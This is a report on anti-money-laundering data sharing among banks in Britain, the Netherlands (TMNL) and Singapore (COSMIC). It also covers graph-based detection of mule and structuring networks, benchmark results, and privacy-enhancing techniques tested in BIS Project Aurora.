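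Section 188 covers sharing directly between two firms, and section 189 lets certain firms, including banks, share through a third party such as a common database. A firm can answer another's request, or it can send a warning once it has decided to act against a customer, for instance by closing an account. The condition for sending a warning is stricter than the American one. A British bank with only a vague worry about three accounts could not warn the whole sector about them under the Act. It could ask only firms it had reason to believe held useful information, and in the example it does not know which firms those are.

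There is little evidence that British firms make much use of these provisions. In 2026, three years after the Act, the security minister spoke to Parliament about firms' fear of legal challenge. A clear statute has evidently not been enough to remove that fear, so American banks may stay cautious even if Congress passes the law they want.

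## Shared transaction monitoring in the Netherlands and Singapore

British and American banks pool information only about customers already under suspicion. In 2020 five Dutch banks set up a company to search ordinary business payments as well, most of them made by customers nobody suspected. The company was a transaction monitoring utility, the industry's term for a body that analyses several banks' transactions together. In 2024 the Dutch banks decided to wind it down. Singapore launched a platform for exchanging information about suspicious customers that same year, and has since begun testing its own transaction pool.

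### How the Dutch utility worked

In September 2019 ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank gave themselves six months to find out whether joint monitoring was technically feasible and what legal problems it would raise (ABN AMRO, *Dutch banks join forces to fight money-laundering*, 2019). They founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in July 2020 and began designing it with the consultancy Deloitte.

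TMNL started with corporate clients, according to *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring* (2020), a report by a specialist news service. This reduced the privacy problem, because EU data protection law protects people and not companies. The law still covered sole traders and individuals who pay a business.

Before sending its payment records, each bank replaced the details that identified customers with codes, a step known as pseudonymisation. Records from different banks can be linked only if the same account has the same code in all of them. Suppose three companies at ING and four at Rabobank all pay one company at ABN AMRO. With matching codes, an analyst sees seven accounts paying an eighth without learning any of the names.

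TMNL's models looked for unusual patterns that individual banks could not identify. When a model found one, TMNL alerted the bank concerned. The bank could then turn the code back into a name, check the customer's file and decide whether to report the customer to the Dutch FIU. Each bank also kept running its own monitoring, which TMNL supplemented, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

There is little public evidence of what the shared monitoring found. *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (Siegers, 2024) gives an insider's account of the company's impact and lessons, and cites a growing consensus that more data sharing would help. But an outsider can't readily tell how many of TMNL's alerts led to reports, how many were false, or how many networks it found that no single bank had seen. Criminals launder an estimated €16 billion a year in the Netherlands, according to AML Intelligence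 (2023), and nobody can say how much of that the pool helped uncover.

On paper, this design is better suited to detecting funds spread across many institutions than anything in Britain or America. If all 20 institutions in the earlier example joined such a pool, and the 60 accounts belonged to companies that paid one collector, the software could find the accounts without a tip-off. The pool would miss the whole scheme if the accounts belonged to private individuals. As with section 314(b), it would also miss accounts at institutions that had not joined. By November 2023, TMNL was inviting other banks to join.

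### Why the banks gave it up

TMNL faced legal difficulty in the Netherlands before the EU acted. The Dutch anti-money laundering act, known as the Wwft, restricts what a bank may outsource. In 2023, De Nederlandsche Bank, the central bank and banking supervisor, proposed guidance under which banks would have to do the ongoing monitoring of their customers and transactions themselves. In its reply, TMNL asked the central bank to recognise that monitoring has four main elements, including designing the process and carrying it out. It presumably hoped that banks could hand over some of these and remain responsible for the rest.

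The campaign group Human Rights in Finance.EU thought the five banks were breaking the law by outsourcing their monitoring to TMNL, and in February 2024 it asked the central bank to take action against them. By April it had seen no sign that the central bank had started on the request, so it sent a formal notice of default (*In gebreke stelling en 3 WOO-verzoeken HRIF.EU aan DNB*, 2024).

The Dutch government had proposed a law that would have let more banks combine and analyse their customers' payment data. In October 2022 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned that the bill could lead to unprecedented mass surveillance by banks. It objected to banks putting ordinary people's payments into a central system and searching them with algorithms, and feared that people could wrongly lose access to banking.

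In late February 2024, the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* reported that TMNL's set-up did not comply with the coming EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, according to Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*. An EU regulation overrides national law, so the Dutch bill could not have saved the pool for long even if parliament had passed it.

The banks reached the same conclusion in early July 2024, within days of the regulation's entry into force. O'Donoghue's *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* reports that they decided TMNL's current model was incompatible with the regulation and said they would explore a compatible one. The relevant rules did not apply for another three years, but the banks probably saw little point in spending more on a system they would have to switch off, particularly with a complaint about it already before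 their supervisor.

### What Article 75 permits

From 10 July 2027, Article 75 of the regulation allows banks and other regulated firms to form partnerships for sharing information, which public authorities can also join. Members may share their suspicions and data on customers' identities, transactions, sources of funds and risk factors, but only where strictly necessary for checking customers or reporting suspicions.

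The article also restricts whose information they may exchange. A customer must fall into at least one of these groups:

- customers whose behaviour or transactions carry a higher risk of money laundering, related crimes or terrorist financing, as identified in official risk assessments;
- customers in situations for which the regulation demands extra checks, such as politicians and people dealing with high-risk countries;
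- customers about whom a bank needs more information before it can tell whether they are higher-risk.

TMNL could not meet this condition because it collected payment data on business customers generally. The last group is the vaguest, but a narrow reading seems more likely, because the other two groups would be pointless if supervisors let a bank argue that it needs more information about nearly everyone.

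Partnerships must notify their supervisors before they start, and must assess the effect on people's privacy. The supervisors then check the arrangements, consulting the data protection authorities where relevant. A bank must make its own assessment of information from another member before turning a customer away because of it, and must record where the information came from. Members may share the output of AI and other algorithms only if people have adequately overseen the process.

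The consultancy Projective Group, in its *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025), counts TMNL as a failure but sees more room for sharing data under the new EU rules. Both views can be right, because Article 75 gives banks a clear legal basis for exchanging information that names risky customers, much as American banks do under section 314(b). But it does not let them search everyone's payments, including those of customers who have given no cause for concern.

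### How COSMIC works

Singapore built its platform, COSMIC, around suspicious customers from the start. The name stands for Collaborative Sharing of Money Laundering/Terrorism Financing Information and Cases. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, developed it with DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered, and launched it on 1 April 2024. The Edge Singapore reports an estimate that the six banks have over 90% of the commercial banking market for small and medium-sized firms.

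COSMIC covers three risks in commercial banking: the misuse of companies and other legal entities, for instance through shell companies; the misuse of trade finance, for instance through invoices for goods that never ship; and proliferation financing, which means paying for the spread of weapons of mass destruction. According to a ministerial reply carried by Publicnow (2024), the platform targets criminals who hold accounts at several banks to exploit the lack of communication between them.

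A bank may share information about a customer only if the customer shows "objectively-defined indicators of suspicion", or red flags, and these cross a set threshold. Suppose a small trading company receives payments far larger than its declared business could explain, and quickly sends them to a company at a second bank. COSMIC gives the first bank three ways to act:

- **Request:** it can ask the second bank about the companies, to help it decide whether its concerns are justified.
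- **Provide:** if the red flags are more serious and cross a higher threshold, it can send what it knows to the second bank without waiting for a question.
- **Alert:** if it has reported the company to the authorities and decided to end the relationship, it can put the company on a watchlist that the other members can check.

The first two help banks that already deal with the company or its trading partners. The watchlist also protects a bank that the company approaches after losing its account.

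A 2023 amendment to the Financial Services and Markets Act lets banks share customer information through COSMIC despite restrictions in other laws or in contracts, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bill introduced to establish platform for financial institutions to share information* explains. It also protects banks from civil liability if they act in good faith and with reasonable care. Banks may use COSMIC only to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing.

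The thresholds currently permit sharing but do not require it. MAS planned to make parts of it mandatory after an initial phase of about two years, which would have ended around April 2026. A month later, Sun (2026), in *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*, still described the sharing as voluntary. Perera, speaking as an opposition member of parliament, had said in *On the Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Bill* that the bill made it clear when a bank could share information but was less clear about when it had to, and that banks might overwhelm the authorities with questions.

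Voluntary sharing is probably less of a weakness in Singapore than in the United States, where thousands of institutions can ignore each other's messages. COSMIC has six members, which helped build it, and their regulator can see how they use it.

### Results and expansion

The best evidence on COSMIC comes from the *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. In COSMIC's first year, banks filed 461 additional suspicious transaction reports, Singapore's name for SARs, with a total value of over S$1.6 billion (about US$1.2 billion). They also closed 1,152 suspicious accounts. Sharing led directly to the discovery of two suspicious networks, and MAS and the banks found several more through further checks.

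The reports average about S$3.5 million each, so COSMIC is catching large corporate cases, much larger than the earlier example, in which each account collects $8,000. The total is the value of activity that banks reported, and some of it may prove innocent. Singapore's FIU passes on about 11% of the reports it receives, and roughly 17% of those lead to an investigation. At these rates, 461 reports would lead to about nine investigations. Reports that draw on several banks' information are probably better than average, so the true number could be higher.

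MAS has been pressing the largest retail banks and the digital banks to improve their own controls, including with data analytics. According to FATF, this programme produced 270 reports in the second quarter of 2022 and 2,694 in the same quarter of 2024. The 2024 figure is almost six times the number of reports from COSMIC's whole first year. But the number of reports does not measure the advantage of sharing, which uncovered two networks that a bank working alone could not have put together.

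FATF recommended expanding COSMIC to more institutions and more kinds of risk. The government promised on the day FATF's report came out to add other major banks and to allow sharing in "significant cases", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (2026). MAS plans to finish the expansion within two years, Fintech News Singapore reported in August 2026. MAS is wary of "de-risking", in which banks drop customers who seem risky rather than look into them. If a warning about a company is wrong, sending it to more banks will make it harder for that company to find an account.

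| | TMNL | COSMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the search | TMNL's models, without a named suspect | A bank that has seen red flags in a customer |
| Whose data leave the bank | Business customers generally | Customers whose red flags cross a threshold |
| What form the data take | Payment records with coded identities | Information about named customers |
| Can it find unknown networks? | Yes in principle, if payments link accounts at member banks; little public evidence | Yes, if at least one member already looks suspicious; two found directly in the first year |
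| Safeguards for customers | Coded identities; each bank investigates its own customers | Thresholds; confidentiality duties; no account closure on shared information alone |
| Legal basis | Existing Dutch law, disputed | An act written for the purpose |
| Status | Wind-down announced in July 2024 | Expanding |

MAS can also find networks in COSMIC that the member banks miss. It planned from the start to search the shared information itself, according to A-Team Insight's *Monetary Authority of Singapore plans shared data platform to combat money laundering*. If three banks each share a concern about a different company, MAS could notice that all three companies have the same director. Like Data Fusion in Britain, this is discovery-driven analysis, but only of customers whom banks have already picked out.

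### Is it proportionate to search everyone's payments?

European law allows an intrusion into people's privacy only if it is necessary and proportionate to its aim. Critics say a pool of ordinary payments fails this test because almost everyone in it is innocent. If the 60 accounts in the example were in a pool of two million, the system would process the records of about 33,000 other accounts for each one it was looking for. Payments can reveal a person's illnesses, religion, politics and relationships. Replacing names with codes offers limited protection, since a bank has to be able to reverse the codes to act on an alert.

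Critics also object to private companies doing the searching. PrivacyWeb's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken* argues that the Dutch banks had stopped acting as gatekeepers and were practically doing detective work, which blurs the line between public and private tasks. Police normally need some grounds before they can look through a person's bank records, but a pool would let private companies look first and find the grounds later. A wrongly flagged customer might lose an account without learning why.

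Supporters reply that banks must already monitor every customer's transactions, so the pool only does the same job better. Those quoted by Pinsent Masons add that banks have struggled to do this cost-effectively on their own, and that it is time to use AI. Banks do already monitor everyone, but that is a weak answer because a pool creates a new record of how a customer's payments connect across banks. No bank held that record before the pool, and the customer could not have expected one to.

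The supporters' better argument is that pooling is necessary, because no milder kind of sharing can find networks whose members all look ordinary. How far this justifies a pool depends on how many such networks it finds and how many innocent people it flags. TMNL existed for four years without publishing good figures on either. On the evidence available, lawmakers had reason to refuse a pool covering everyone, though they could have allowed a limited trial that had to publish its results.

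Singapore is now running a trial that could supply some of this evidence. In May 2026 MAS announced that it was combining data from five banks to train models that spot scams before customers lose money. The Business Times' *MAS partners banking industry to tap AI, machine learning* describes the safeguards. The banks hash account numbers, using a formula to replace each with a code, so that only the bank that supplied a number can recognise it. Only authorised staff can use the data, in a monitored setting, and MAS will delete all of it when the trial ends.

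MAS is planning a permanent system but has not yet published any results from the trial. In November 2026 the deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, who chairs MAS, said that the trial would shape an industry-wide Scam Detection Utility. A design study starting in early 2027 will cover how to govern and run the utility (The Business Times, *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions*, 2026).

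A data pool for detecting scams is easier to test than TMNL was, because scam victims complain. According to FATF, such complaints started over 80% of Singapore's money laundering investigations. They give analysts confirmed cases to train the models and check which scams the models missed. Nobody complains when drug money builds up in 60 quiet accounts, so a model that does well on scams may do much worse at detecting dispersed accumulation, and the trial would not reveal that weakness.

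## Finding mule and structuring networks with graph analysis

Most methods for working out which accounts in a pool belong together treat the payments as a network, or graph. Each account is a node, and each payment is a separate edge, or link between two nodes, with a direction, a date and an amount.

Money laundering often forms patterns in this graph that are hard to spot by looking at one transaction at a time, as van den Beukel and Rožanec note in *Tide* (2026), which presents a generator of simulated laundering data. A $1,000 transfer to a flatmate looks the same as a $1,000 transfer to a criminal until someone checks who else is paying the recipient.

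### Six payment patterns

*Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) simulates a world of people, companies and banks in which criminals launder money using eight patterns and other methods. The table describes the six patterns most relevant here.

| Pattern | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-in | Several accounts pay one account | Ten mules each send $900 to a collector |
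| Fan-out | One account pays several | A fraudster sends $900 to each of ten mules |
| Scatter-gather | One account pays several others, which all pay the same final account | A sends $3,000 each to B, C and D, and all three send it on to E |
| Gather-scatter | Several accounts pay one account, which pays several others | Five dealers pay a shell company, which pays four suppliers |
| Cycle | Money moves along a chain and returns to its starting point | A pays B, B pays C, and C pays A |
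| Stack | One group of accounts pays a second group, which pays a third | Two accounts pay three others, which pay two more |

These definitions are very broad. A fan-in needs only two payers, so anyone who receives a salary and a tax refund has one. A useful method therefore has to consider the shape along with how many accounts take part, how much they send and how quickly.

### From simple counts to neural networks

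The simplest method describes each account with a few numbers, or features, chosen by an analyst. Common features are the number of counterparties, the balance between money coming in and going out, and the speed at which money passes through. *TRACK* (Lim, Tae and colleagues, 2026) measures that speed with two features, the time since the last incoming transfer and the size of the current payment relative to that transfer. If an account receives $1,000 at noon and sends $950 at two o'clock, the features are two hours and 0.95. A model, often one made of many small decision trees such as XGBoost, then learns from past cases which combinations of features are suspicious. A bank can calculate most of these features from its own records, so this method gains relatively little from pooling.

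Another method is to search the graph for the patterns themselves. The search needs a time window, because over a long enough period almost any group of accounts will have a chain of payments between them. Altman's team used six hours for scatter-gather patterns and one day for everything else, including cycles of up to ten steps. An operator who let money sit in each mule's account for a week would escape a six-hour search. A longer window would catch the delayed transfers but produce more chance matches and take more computing.

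*GARG-AML against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) scores how closely the network around an account resembles a scatter-gather, instead of looking for exact matches. The simpler version of the score ignores the direction of payments. It compares the account's direct counterparties (the middle group) with the accounts one step beyond them (the far group). It takes the share of possible links between the two groups that exist, and subtracts the share of possible links that exist within each group. The score runs from −1 to 1.

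In the table's scatter-gather example, the mules B, C and D are the middle group and E is the far group. All three mules are linked to E and none are linked to each other, so A scores 1. If B also paid C, one of the three possible links among the mules would exist, and the score would fall to two-thirds. If all three mules paid each other, it would fall to zero. An operator who knew the formula could hide the network by adding a few payments between mules, although those payments might attract attention in other ways.

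The score also depends on where the mules' money comes from. Suppose 60 mules pay one collector. If a single account funded all of them, the collector scores 1. But if each mule received money from a different person, only 60 of the 3,600 possible links between payers and mules exist. The collector then scores about 0.02, so a method designed for scatter-gather can miss a large fan-in almost completely.

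Community detection splits the graph into groups whose members pay each other much more than they pay outsiders. A ring of mules who do little else with their accounts may show up as a small, tight group. Deprez's team uses the standard Louvain method to simplify the graph before scoring. Otherwise, a utility company that everyone pays would put a huge number of customers within two steps of each other. But the simplification discards all payments between groups, so it can split a laundering scheme into disconnected parts.

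Graph neural networks (GNNs) learn what to look for from labelled cases. They start with a list of numbers describing each account and update it in rounds, a process called message passing. One common version of the update is:

new h(v) = f( A × h(v) + B × average of h(u) over all neighbours u of v )

Here h(v) is the current list of numbers for account v. The network averages the lists of the accounts that v transacts with, weights the result by B, and adds v's own list, weighted by A. The function f then replaces negative numbers with zero. After one round, an account's numbers reflect its direct counterparties, and after two they also reflect its counterparties' counterparties. A final step turns the numbers into a probability that the account is illicit. Training adjusts A and B until these probabilities fit the labelled cases as well as possible.

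Averaging the neighbours' numbers can hide how many accounts are paying into an account. If 60 similar mules pay one account and three similar mules pay another, the two averages are about the same. Some graph neural networks preserve the difference by adding the neighbours' numbers instead, or by including the number of counterparties as a feature.

### Where the 60 accounts send their money

How much pooled data improves any of these methods depends on where the money goes. In the earlier example, 60 accounts at 20 institutions each receive $8,000 over eight weeks.

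Suppose all 60 pay one collecting account at a twenty-first bank. That bank can find the pattern without a partner, because its own records contain the entire fan-in of 60 payers and $480,000. Other banks could add information about the payers, such as that most of them opened their accounts in the same month, which might help it distinguish a mule ring from a landlord with 60 tenants. But if the collecting bank misses the scheme, the likely cause is weak monitoring rather than missing data.

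Suppose the operator adds a layer. The 60 accounts pay six intermediate accounts at six other banks, with ten paying into each. Each intermediate account receives $80,000 and sends it to a final account at a seventh bank. Each of the six banks sees ten people paying one customer, who pays somebody else. The seventh bank sees six payers. Only the banks' combined data shows all 60 accounts. An analyst could find them by following the payments two steps back from the final account.

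The seven banks that hold the intermediate and final accounts could produce this joined view without the 20 institutions where the mules hold their accounts. Both the sender's and the recipient's bank record each payment, so those seven banks together have records of all 66 links.

A bank could still catch part of this scheme alone, because $80,000 moving in and straight out of one account is fairly conspicuous. If one of the six banks reported its intermediate account and the ten payers, the report would expose a sixth of the collection. Investigators could then trace the rest, but requests and subpoenas would slow them down.

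*Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (Tian, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find schemes that cross from one institution to another. The first institution lists, for each of its accounts, the payments to the second institution that trace back to that account. The second institution lists, for each of its accounts, the incoming payments that eventually reach it. If a list from one institution nearly matches a list from the other, the two accounts are probably the ends of a scatter-gather. The institutions compare scrambled summaries of the lists, so neither has to hand over its graph.

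Finally, suppose the money never converges. It comes from unrelated payers, and the operator spends it on ordinary purchases or withdraws it as cash directly from the 60 accounts. The payment graph then contains 60 accounts that look like they belong to 60 people on modest wages, and even pooling the payment records of every bank would not connect them.

Links other than payments might also connect accounts. Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, built a graph that includes addresses and postal codes as nodes, so two accounts at the same address are two steps apart even if they never pay the same person. Matching such details across institutions is a separate problem, and it is harder when customers use false identities.

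Pooling payment data therefore adds most when money converges in stages, through accounts at different banks. An operator could keep the money separate, but that limits what they can do with it. Someone buying a $480,000 house, for example, will probably have to gather the money somewhere first.

### What the benchmarks show

Researchers compare detection methods on shared datasets, or benchmarks. The table uses two measures that combine precision and recall. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, so it is high only if both are high. Average precision summarises how precise a model's ranking of accounts remains as recall rises. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of accounts that are illicit.

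| Study and data | Transactions | Illicit share | Measure | Best tree model | Best graph model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and colleagues, simulated, more laundering | 5 million | 1 in 981 transactions | F1 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Altman and colleagues, simulated, less laundering | 31 million | 1 in 1,948 transactions | F1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Lim and colleagues, using Altman's 5 million transactions | 5 million | 1.1% of accounts | Average precision | 0.14 | 0.43 |
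| Lim and colleagues, real interbank payments | 4.7 million | 2.1% of accounts | Average precision | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Ahmad and Deodhar, Indian retail banking | 238 million | 2.6% of accounts | Average precision | 0.73 | 0.86 |

On Altman's harder dataset, the best graph neural network found about 20% of the laundering transactions, and about 37% of its flags were correct. Recall may be low partly because much of the laundering has no distinctive shape. In the largest of the datasets with less laundering, about four-fifths of the laundering transactions follow none of the eight patterns. The simulator counts every payment funded by crime as laundering, including wages a crime boss pays staff. That dataset also has no pattern with more than 18 accounts on one side, so scores on it do not measure how well a model would find a ring of 60.

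Altman's tree models do as well as the neural networks because they use features from a pattern search. In Lim's test on the same 5 million transactions, tree models without these features did far worse than the best graph model. The two tests are not quite comparable, since Altman's models classified transactions and Lim's classified accounts. Still, having information about the transaction network seems to matter more than whether the model is a neural network.

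Ahmad and Deodhar's results fit this view. They describe their data as five years of retail banking at Indian institutions, published by the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub. The test set contained 373 confirmed mules among 14,110 accounts. Their graph neural network found 337 of the mules, with 68 false alarms. The tree model with the best F1 found 222, but the tree models had no information about neighbouring accounts. The graph model's advantage also depended on how many neighbours it examined. Increasing that number raised its average precision from 0.75 to 0.82, nearly as large a gain as its whole lead over the best tree model. (The 0.86 in the table belongs to a more complex graph model, which ranked accounts better but found fewer mules at its chosen threshold.)

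A small investigation team might not notice the graph models' advantage, because it appeared only further down the rankings. Among the 100 accounts each model ranked most suspicious, XGBoost was correct on 99 and the two graph models on 92 and 96. Among the top 500, about 68% of the graph models' flags were correct, compared with 56% for the tree models.

The researchers scored each mule using its history up to one day before its investigation concluded. In the 60-account example, the eight weeks of payments could have ended long before then. The results therefore show that the model can recognise a mule with a long record, but not how early it could have done so.

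Lim's team tested their methods on real payments between banks, and XGBoost outperformed every graph model they compared it with. The team's own model, TRACK, did slightly better than XGBoost, with an average precision of 0.67. TRACK attaches the recent history of both accounts to each payment instead of passing messages around the graph. About 95 of its first 100 alerts were correct. However, the test counted an account as illicit if it was on either side of a flagged payment, so some of these accounts could belong to victims.

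It is unclear why network information helped so little on the interbank data. One possible explanation is that real labels come from cases somebody has already noticed, and people tend to notice accounts that look odd on their own. If so, tests on real data understate how useful network analysis is against careful operators, whose accounts each look ordinary.

### One bank's data against several banks' data

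Altman's team also compared what banks could find alone and together, using the 30 busiest banks in two of their simulated datasets. They tested three arrangements: each bank trained a model on its own transactions, the banks trained a model together but kept separate graphs, or the banks shared both the model and all their transactions. F1 scores generally rose when banks shared a model, and rose further when they also shared their transactions.

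The layered version of the 60-account scheme would lead us to expect the gain from a shared graph, because a bank's own graph stops at its customers' direct counterparties. BIS also found an advantage for joint analysis in its Aurora experiment. Both results come from simulated payments, and nobody appears to have published the same comparison on real ones.

Tian's team came closest to a real test by searching payments within and between Alipay, the Chinese mobile payment platform, and E-Commerce Bank. After removing irrelevant transactions, they had about 49 million accounts and 34 million transactions. They randomly picked 100 of the groups their method found and checked whether anyone had reported the accounts as illegal. In 59 groups, more than half of the accounts were already known to be illicit. Another 39 contained at least one illicit account, and two were not laundering groups.

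This is good evidence that the method finds real criminal groups across two institutions. But the researchers confirmed the groups using accounts that had already been caught, so at least part of each group was already known. They also did not measure the method's recall on real payments or test how many of the groups Alipay or the bank could have found alone. Without that second test, the benefit of joining the data is unmeasured.

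### Why the scores may not hold up in practice

Real data contain few confirmed cases, and undiscovered cases can be mislabelled as honest. Ahmad and Deodhar treated every account without a confirmed case against it as honest, which they acknowledge teaches the model that an undetected mule ring is normal. If the model flags such a ring anyway, the test counts this as a mistake. Training data labelled this way would mislabel a dispersed scheme that no bank has detected.

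Simulated data solve the labelling problem because the researchers know where all the crime is, but the researchers also decide what that crime looks like. TRACK's average precision was 0.47 on Altman's data but 0.93 and almost 1 on data from two other simulators, so a good score may reflect the simulator more than the method. Planting patterns in a finished network can also favour methods that look for those patterns, as Deprez's team warns.

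Their own tests on simulated networks show that detection depends heavily on how the mules are disguised. One measure was the chance that a model ranks a random illicit account above a random honest one, which is 50% for guesswork. A decision tree using their scores reached about 98% when the mule ring had no links to the rest of the network, and 94% when new mules moved money between existing accounts. It reached only 74% when the mules were existing accounts with payments of their own, which is the kind a careful operator would choose.

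Criminals also change their behaviour. *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (2025) claims that existing methods often fail when laundering tactics change quickly. In Altman's experiments, XGBoost scored an F1 of 0.63 on the small dataset with more laundering, but models trained on data with more laundering scored zero on the small dataset where criminals launder about half as often. Five rounds of extra training on the new data raised a neural network's score from zero to 0.27. A change in behaviour does not always ruin a model, though. On the medium-sized data, all the transferred models beat models of the same kind trained there from scratch, and the neural network scored 0.37 instead of 0.28. A bank would have trouble telling whether its own model still worked, because it would need fresh labelled cases to check.

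Finally, innocent people produce all the same patterns. A payroll is a fan-out, and flatmates who send their shares of the bills to one person form a fan-in. A wholesaler that collects from many shops and pays many suppliers forms a gather-scatter. Altman's simulator includes ordinary salaries and pensions, but the headline scores do not separate false alarms about payrolls from other mistakes.

The same false alarm rate also lowers precision more where mules are rarer. Ahmad and Deodhar's model wrongly flagged only 0.5% of honest accounts, but mules made up 2.6% of the accounts in their data. If mules made up 0.1% of a bank's accounts and the model's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 83% to about 15%.

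## Project Aurora and joint analysis of encrypted data

Network analysis can find more when it covers several banks' payments, but the Dutch banks' experience shows that pooling those payments lawfully is hard. Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) let people compute on data while limiting who can read it. With good enough PETs, banks could search their joint payment network without showing each other their customers' records. BIS tested this idea in Project Aurora using homomorphic encryption, local differential privacy and federated learning. It discussed secure multi-party computation and private set intersection but did not test them.

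### Adding up amounts that nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only someone with the key can read. The Paillier scheme, a standard method for adding encrypted numbers, is simple enough to work through by hand with a key much smaller than real use requires.

Suppose two banks have sent $3,000 and $4,000 to the same account and want a server to add the amounts without seeing them. Working in thousands, each bank takes its amount m, picks a random number r, and calculates

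c = (1 + 15m) × r¹⁵

It then divides c by 225 and keeps only the remainder. The first bank picks r = 2 and gets 53. The second picks r = 7 and gets 223. The server multiplies 53 by 223, divides the result by 225 and keeps the remainder, 119.

To decrypt 119, the key holder raises it to the fourth power and divides by 225, leaving a remainder of 196. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 15 gives 13. Multiplying by 4 gives 52, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 15, so the total is $7,000.

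The number 15 is public, but working out how to decrypt requires knowing that it is 3 × 5. Real keys use prime numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to recover them from their product.

Paillier can only add encrypted numbers. Fully homomorphic encryption can also multiply them by each other, which allows much more complex calculations, including machine learning, but it takes far more computing power.

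Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result while keeping their own inputs private. Suppose banks A, B and C have sent $3,000, $5,000 and $4,000 to one account. Each bank splits its amount, in thousands, into three random-looking shares that add up to the amount when only the last two digits of the sum are kept. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other banks.

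| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A splits 3 | 41 | 27 | 35 | 103 |
| B splits 5 | 60 | 18 | 27 | 105 |
| C splits 4 | 12 | 70 | 22 | 104 |
| Last two digits of column total | 13 | 15 | 84 | 112 |

Each bank announces the last two digits of its column total. Those three numbers add up to 112, whose last two digits are 12, so the account received $12,000. No bank has seen enough shares to work out another's amount. However, if A and B tell each other their amounts, they can subtract them from the total and get C's.

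### Matching lists, adding noise and training together

Private set intersection finds the entries two lists share without revealing the rest. Suppose bank A is worried about accounts 8 and 11, and bank B about accounts 11 and 14. A raises each of its account numbers to a secret power, 3, and divides the results by 23, keeping the remainders, 6 and 20. B does the same with its own secret power, 5, and gets 5 and 15.

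The banks swap these results, and each applies its own power to the other's numbers. A's list becomes 2 and 10, and B's becomes 10 and 17. The order of the two powers makes no difference, so account number 11, which is on both lists, becomes 10 on both. Real systems use numbers too large for either bank to undo the other's step.

Two banks could use this method to compare the accounts their customers pay. In the earlier example of 60 accounts, a match might point to the collector without either bank revealing its full list.

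Local differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to their data before it leaves the bank. A number called epsilon (ε) limits how much anyone can infer from the result. For any two possible true values a and b, and any reported value y,

P(y if the truth is a) ≤ e^ε × P(y if the truth is b)

Suppose a bank reports whether each account received money from abroad, but gives the true answer three-quarters of the time. A "yes" is three times as likely from an account that received foreign money as from one that did not, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. If 400 of 1,000 accounts report "yes", an analyst can estimate the number n that received money from abroad by solving 400 = 0.75n + 0.25(1,000 − n), which gives n = 300. The analyst still can't rely on the answer for any one account.

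For amounts, BIS describes adding noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. If accounts receive between zero and $10,000 and ε is 1, the noise averages $10,000 in size, more than the $8,000 that each of the 60 accounts receives. The average over 10,000 accounts would be off by only about $100. Noise is therefore a much bigger problem for finding mules than for computing statistics, because finding mules requires judging accounts one at a time.

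Federated learning trains one shared model by exchanging model updates instead of data. Each bank trains the model on its own customers and sends the resulting weights, the numbers inside the model, to a central server. The usual way to combine them is federated averaging:

w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

Here w₁ is the first bank's value for a weight, n₁ is the number of training examples at that bank, and n is the total across all K banks. If three banks with 1,000, 2,000 and 7,000 examples get values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the new weight is 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.42 = 0.54. The server sends 0.54 back, the banks train again from that value, and the process repeats.

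### Aurora's simulated launderers

The BIS simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses in six countries, who used 29 financial institutions between them. It modelled their behaviour on real payment patterns. Each record listed the payer, payee, amount, time, payment method, countries and institutions.

The researchers then added two kinds of laundering schemes to the data. In complex layering schemes, illicit money starts in one account, spreads through layers of more and more accounts, and then passes through layers of fewer and fewer until it reaches a final account. The amount falls slightly at each step to represent the mules' pay. Smurfing schemes start with cash deposits below the reporting threshold, and the money then moves through one or more layers of accounts, sometimes over several days.

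The team compared five detection methods. The first was a set of rules like those banks commonly use. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, estimated the probability of laundering from a customer's features, such as how quickly money moved through their accounts. An artificial neural network could learn more complex combinations of features, and a graph neural network (GNN) also used the structure of the payment network. The fifth method, an isolation forest, detected outliers without labelled cases.

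BIS ran each method on three views of the data. The siloed view contained only a single institution's transactions, the national view contained all transactions visible from one country, and the cross-border view covered all six countries.

### Better models or wider data

The rules found at most 25% of the launderers with the siloed view. Machine learning found more than twice as many from the same data. The graph neural network found about 80% with the cross-border view.

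At least 25 of the 55 percentage points gained in going from 25% to 80% came from replacing rules with better models, which a bank can do without sharing anything. Wider data added at most 30 points. This split is approximate because BIS gives the siloed result as a lower bound and the best model may have differed between views.

The reduction in false positives divides in a similar way. For every 1,000 false positives from siloed rules, most of the supervised models, which learn from labelled cases, would produce about 600 with siloed data and 250 with national data. Better models therefore removed about 400 false positives, and national data removed another 350.

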